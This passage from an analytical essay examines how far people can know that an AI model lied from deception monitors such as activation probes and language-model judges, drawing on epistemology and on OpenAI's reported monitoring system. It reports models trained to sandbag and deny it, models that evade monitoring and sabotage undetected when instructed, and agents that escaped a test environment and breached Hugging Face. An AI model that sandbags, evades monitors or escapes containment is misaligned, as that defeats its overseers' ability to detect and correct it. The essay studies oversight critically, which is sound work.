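The held-out test was demanding because the probes had learned mostly from short, artificial conversations but were tested on long episodes in which agents followed instructions to pursue hidden tasks. The strongest probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two test environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language model monitors that read the agents' actions without their reasoning. The probes also cost far less to run in these tests. A monitor that could read the reasoning might have done better.

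The researchers knew from their instructions which episodes contained a hidden task, and a language model then labelled the individual steps, so the labels don't depend on the probes. The threshold is weaker because they set it on the test data itself, at the score that 1% of the negative steps exceeded. That is a fair way to compare detectors, but it means they chose the 1% false positive rate rather than discovering it. For an agent that takes 50 steps, a false positive rate of 1% per step would mean about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in an honest episode, if the errors were independent. The researchers acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in practice. In one environment, they also used a more specific question, about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions produced false positives there, but a company wouldn't always know what to ask about.

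Some of the other test sets leave out difficult cases. The one for false answers on politically sensitive topics includes only replies that a judge rated almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful. An AUROC of 0.98 on those replies doesn't show how well a probe would do on replies rated in between.

The best evidence that the probes respond to more than surface features comes from models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it. The transcripts had the same structure once the researchers removed the reasoning, and a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Since the two models had different training, the probe could in principle have been detecting which model produced the denial. To guard against this, the researchers made a second comparison within each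 model, asking it about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models.

The probes in Cooney and colleagues' study did much worse on trained lies than on prompted ones, so these results look like progress, though a much simpler method did about as well. Asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for one of the most complex probes.

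The probes failed, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model trained to do badly at maths and deny it. The researchers argue that the probes were working correctly and that the model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when it denied having one. This is very close to the experimenters' regress, because a poor result could be due to either the probe or the test case. If researchers reject a test case whenever a probe fails on it, no test can show that the probe is unreliable.

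Some of the paper's other evidence came from activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, but these are also learned detectors that use the same kind of signal. A better test put an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, so that the model had evidence of its own sandbagging. The AUROC rose to 0.93. This supports the paper's explanation, since the score could have stayed low, but the rise could also have come from the change to the text that the model was processing. It would help to separate the two explanations if a model that had not sandbagged honestly denied doing so after a similar example.

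## What people can know through a monitor

If a monitor is an instrument like a fuel gauge, the knowledge belongs to whoever reads it competently. To do that, an auditor needs to know what the training labels recorded, how often the monitor errs on similar cases, and roughly how common deception is among those cases.

### Gauges, witnesses and experts

People also learn from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. A language model judge that writes "this reply is a lie" seems more like a person giving testimony than an instrument giving a reading. On a common view, listeners can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge, so the judge's testimony could give people knowledge that the reply is a lie only if the judge knew it was.

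Jennifer Lackey argues that people can learn something from a speaker who doesn't believe it. Her example is a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because it is on the curriculum. Her pupils still seem to learn that humans evolved. If so, an auditor could learn from a judge model that has no beliefs. But the pupils' knowledge arguably comes from the biologists whose work the teacher consulted, and a judge model's verdict on a particular reply doesn't come from any such expert.

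Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that neither instruments nor experts are a good analogy for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on these networks and asks what justifies them. He thinks a good test record isn't enough to justify this reliance, because networks with equal test scores can behave very differently in use, and a test set can't cover every kind of rare event.

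Scientists have a physical reason to expect a Geiger counter to keep working reliably. Radiation knocks an electron loose from the gas in a tube, that electron frees others, and the counter registers the charge. Users don't have to understand the process. Alchemists, for example, tested for acids with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. Scientists have a theoretical reason to trust a computer simulation, because they know the equations and the methods for solving them. Duede argues that they have neither kind of reason to trust a trained network, because its output depends on a learned function and nobody knows what general principles, if any, that function applies.

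Experts differ from networks because they have reasons that others can check. A physicist who can't follow a proof may believe a theorem because the mathematician is respected and reviewers accepted the proof. These grounds are good only if somebody can assess the proof. Even if a network had reasons, Duede says, nobody could assess them. Tools that explain single outputs mostly estimate how changing the input would change the output. He concludes that relying on networks needs a new kind of justification, perhaps from experiments on the networks, but he doesn't develop this idea in detail.

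A defender of the instrument view could reply that a probe resembles litmus paper, because the monitored model's processing causes the activations that determine the score, and users needn't understand the mechanism. But probes are less consistent than litmus paper, since the same probe can work on one set of lies and fail on another. If researchers found the conditions under which a probe's score always rose with deception, people could rely on it before anyone understood why. Duede's argument fits a language model judge better, but an auditor can at least use the judge's explanation to decide where to look. If the explanation cites a missing log entry, the auditor can check the log instead of relying on the judge.

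### Whether someone has to answer for the system

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which people can betray, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that science needs trust in this sense. Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so they depend on people who can answer for their work. Using instruments is compatible with this trust as long as somebody understands and takes responsibility for them. Nobody can do this for many AI systems, because even the developers can't follow how they reach their results. In one of Koskinen's examples, researchers designed a printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster, and it isn't entirely clear why the patch worked.

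Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In his view, scientists can rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have tested it and convincingly established that it is reliable for the task. AlphaFold2 had an unusually good test, a competition called CASP in which teams predict shapes that other scientists have already determined by experiment but not yet published. The Decoder's *CASP15* reports that in 2020 AlphaFold2 matched the accuracy of experiments on 70 of nearly 100 proteins.

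Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees with Koskinen that science needs trust between people but denies that opacity prevents people from taking responsibility. This seems right, since otherwise developers could escape responsibility by building something too complicated to understand. Somebody can take responsibility for choosing a monitor's threshold, which sets the trade-off between missed lies and false accusations, even if nobody can interpret the monitor's weights.

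Ortmann's reply is convincing for AlphaFold2 but less so for deception monitors. CASP's organisers could compare each prediction with a measured structure, whereas people who test lie detectors usually have to infer what the model believed. Training may also teach a model to avoid detection, a problem with no equivalent in protein prediction. Ortmann's standard is reasonable, but no monitor has yet met it for spontaneous strategic deception.

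### How an operator can lose knowledge

Suppose a monitor flags a coding agent's claim to have run all the tests. The claim is a lie, the monitor is responding to the lie and not to a shortcut, and 95% of its past flags on such tasks were correct. The operator knows this record and believes the flag. Let's grant that she knows the agent lied.

At noon a colleague tells her that on a very similar task last week, only 8 of the monitor's 20 flags were correct. If she thinks today's task is equally likely to resemble the earlier successes or last week's failures, her confidence should fall to about 68%, the average of 95% and 40%. On most accounts of knowledge, she no longer knows that the agent lied, although the verdict is still true and the monitor's way of producing it hasn't changed.

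The colleague's report is a defeater, meaning information that removes a person's justification for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that undercut the link between evidence and conclusion, as this one does, from defeaters that rebut the conclusion, such as a log showing that the agent did run the tests. She can regain her justification by learning, for instance, that last week's monitor had the wrong threshold and that engineers have since corrected it.

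Even a false report can be a defeater. If the colleague misread the results and 18 of the 20 flags were correct, the operator still has reason to doubt the flag until she learns of the mistake. It is less clear whether evidence she hasn't seen can be a defeater. In an example from Gilbert Harman, a woman reads a true newspaper report of an assassination but misses the false denials that almost everyone around her has heard. Harman thought that she doesn't know about the assassination. By the same reasoning, an unread incident report in the operator's inbox could prevent her from knowing. That seems too strict in general, but it is more plausible if reading those reports is part of her job.

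The operator might also ignore her colleague and go on believing the flag. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people in this position can keep their knowledge, because a belief that couldn't easily have been false remains safe even if its holder is stubborn. On her view, the operator is unreasonable but may still know. An employer would have grounds to criticise the operator whether or not she knows, because someone who ignores reports of failure will also ignore accurate reports that a flag is false.

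### Knowing without knowing that one knows

In the morning, the operator may have known that the agent lied but not known that she knew it. Timothy Williamson has argued that such cases are common if knowledge requires safe belief.

To adapt his argument, suppose that a monitor is always right in conversations of up to 100 turns and often wrong in longer ones, that nobody has discovered this limit, and that any conversation could easily have been up to five turns longer. If the monitor correctly flags a lie in a conversation of 93 turns, the auditor's belief is safe, because the conversation couldn't easily have passed 100 turns. So she may know that the model lied. But the conversation could easily have had 97 turns, and then she wouldn't have known, because it could easily have had 102. Her belief that she knows is therefore unsafe. To know that she knows, she would need a conversation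 of at most 90 turns.

Some philosophers reject this result, partly because it sounds absurd to say "the model lied, but I can't tell whether I know that it did". Even so, the example shows what validation adds for users. If auditors discovered the 100-turn limit, every verdict would stay the same, but they could tell which verdicts to believe, which would bring them closer to the reflective knowledge that Sosa describes.

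### Teams of people and monitors

Knowledge that a model lied may also depend on several people. For example, an engineer might know the monitor's error rates, while an operator has seen the flag and an investigator has compared the reply with the logs. Each may have too little evidence to know alone that the model lied. Even after they share their evidence, each relies on work they haven't checked. John Hardwig, whose work started much of the debate Koskinen discusses, thought that in such cases either the group knows, or its members know partly through trust.

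Philosophers disagree more about whether the monitor belongs to the group. Ronald Giere held that the Hubble Space Telescope and its staff form a single system that produces knowledge, but that only the people in it are agents, since only they can take responsibility. Andy Clark thinks an instrument can become part of a person's mind, though normally only if the person accepts its information more or less automatically. An auditor who reads every flagged reply before believing the flag doesn't meet this condition, and accepting flags automatically is probably too trusting. Zakharova argues in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge even though its principles are opaque to people, as long as that knowledge is properly integrated into the collective work of science. A monitor would fail a similar condition if nobody followed up on its flags.

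Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, ask instead when outsiders, such as regulators, may accept a team's output. They answer that the interaction between person and AI system must be a reliable process. They treat complementarity, in which the team makes less error than either the person or the AI system alone, as evidence of reliability but not as a requirement or proof. A team that always defers to a perfect monitor is reliable without complementarity, since it can't do better than the monitor. A poor auditor and a poor monitor might do better together than either does alone and still perform badly.

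Complementarity, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which human-AI teams often did better than people alone but, on average, did not beat the better partner. On prediction tasks, which resemble lie detection more than creative tasks do, teams did worse on average than the better partner. So a company can't assume that adding a human reviewer makes a monitor more accurate.

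The measure of error matters too. In an invented example, a monitor and an auditor each check 1,000 replies, 100 of which are lies. The auditor then reviews only the monitor's flags and dismisses 85 of the 90 false alarms, but also 30 of the 90 correct flags. This review reduces the total number of errors by 55 but increases the number of missed lies by 30.

| | Lies missed | Honest replies accused | Total errors | Total if a missed lie counts 200 times |
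|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 10 | 90 | 100 | 2,090 |
| Auditor alone | 40 | 20 | 60 | 8,020 |
| Auditor reviewing flags | 40 | 5 | 45 | 8,005 |

The team achieves complementarity if all errors count equally. But if missed lies are much worse than false accusations, the company would do far better to act on the monitor's flags without letting the auditor dismiss them. Ferrario and colleagues allow for other measures of loss, so before developers test a team, they can choose a measure that reflects how bad each kind of error is.

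### Acting on a small probability

John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley have argued that people should treat a claim as a reason for action only if they know it. Monitors seem to provide easy counterexamples. Suppose that an investigation costs 1, an undetected deception costs 200, and investigating always averts the loss. If the probability of deception is p, investigating pays when

200p > 1, so p > 0.5%

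The monitor described earlier, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, meets this standard even when only 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive. A flagged reply then has about a 0.94% chance of being deceptive, so investigating it averts an expected loss of about 1.9 at a cost of 1. Investigating a randomly chosen reply averts an expected loss of only 0.02. The flag makes an investigation worthwhile even though the reply is almost certainly honest. If investigations uncover only half of all deceptions, the threshold rises to 1% and the flag no longer justifies an investigation.

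Hawthorne and Stanley can answer that the auditor is acting on the claim that the chance of a lie is above 0.5%, which she may know, and not on the claim that the model lied. But auditors often don't know the base rate, so they don't know this probability either. An auditor who considers 0.1% and 5% equally likely to be the chance that a flag is correct should still investigate, because the average is 2.55%, which is above 0.5%. Defenders of the principle could say that she at least knows what her evidence is. This saves the principle, but it then permits action on almost any evidence, and what she should do depends mostly on the probabilities and the consequences of each choice.

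Knowing something may not be enough to justify acting on it. Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who knows which of a patient's kidneys is diseased but should still check the chart before operating. Similarly, a developer who knows that a model lied might still need to check before destroying the model's only copy.

### Accusing a model and closing an inquiry

Publicly stating that a model lied seems to require stronger evidence than opening an investigation, partly because a false accusation can do much more harm than a true one does good. If a true accusation does 1 unit of good and a false one does 49 units of harm, making the accusation is worthwhile on average only when the probability of a lie exceeds 98%. An auditor can also easily report instead that the monitor flagged the reply and how often such flags have been correct.

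The stakes don't explain everything, though. It seems wrong to tell a friend flatly that her lottery ticket has lost before seeing the result, even if nothing depends on it. Williamson explains this by arguing that people should assert only what they know, which is also why "How do you know?" is a fair response. Lackey disagrees, arguing that the teacher can properly assert that humans evolved even though she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. But the teacher has excellent evidence from biology, so her case gives little support to an auditor who makes a flat accusation based only on a flag.

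Closing an inquiry because a monitor found nothing can also require very strong evidence. With the same stakes as before, stopping makes sense only if the chance of deception is below 0.5%. When 1 reply in 10 is deceptive, the monitor's "honest" verdicts are wrong about 0.56% of the time, so investigating even the replies it passed is slightly better than stopping. When 1 reply in 100 is deceptive, those verdicts are wrong only about 0.05% of the time, so stopping is better.

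This calculation leaves out another drawback of stopping. If nobody ever checks the replies a monitor passes, its misses go unrecorded and users can't tell if it has stopped working. A company may therefore have reason to check a random sample even when checking any single reply isn't worthwhile. Vandenburgh's view that people need knowledge to stop inquiring would set an even higher standard, because a low probability of error doesn't guarantee knowledge.

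### What OpenAI relies on monitoring for

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, describes alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour by its models, and monitoring as an additional layer that also helps the company find problems to fix. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. The overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. These findings come largely from tests with such instructions. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

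OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes the company's internal system in more detail. Activation probes screen the traffic, a language model reviews what they flag, and automated investigators examine the remaining cases before people respond. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many risks as possible and accepts some false alarms. This fits the argument about weighing false alarms against missed risks, since a flag from a probe only triggers a closer look.

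OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. If the probes passed a million items and the reviewer found 5 real problems among the 50,000 sampled, the full million would probably contain about 100, plus any the reviewer missed. Some of the most closely watched traffic, including frontier reinforcement learning runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

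OpenAI tested the system on a recording of an earlier incident, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence about new incidents, because OpenAI expanded the system after that incident. A live case from September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But neither case shows how many incidents the system misses.

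In newer statements from November, monitoring is still one layer among several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it alongside alignment, isolated test environments and safeguards that block actions. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in some tests the model evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The researchers based this on measures of how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write, and they acknowledge that both are imperfect proxies. The paper also calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough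 to train or use. If models become harder to monitor, an alert can still justify an investigation. But a safety case that cites the absence of alerts depends on the monitor's ability to catch misbehaviour, so OpenAI's own findings undermine that argument unless other evidence makes up for the lost monitorability.
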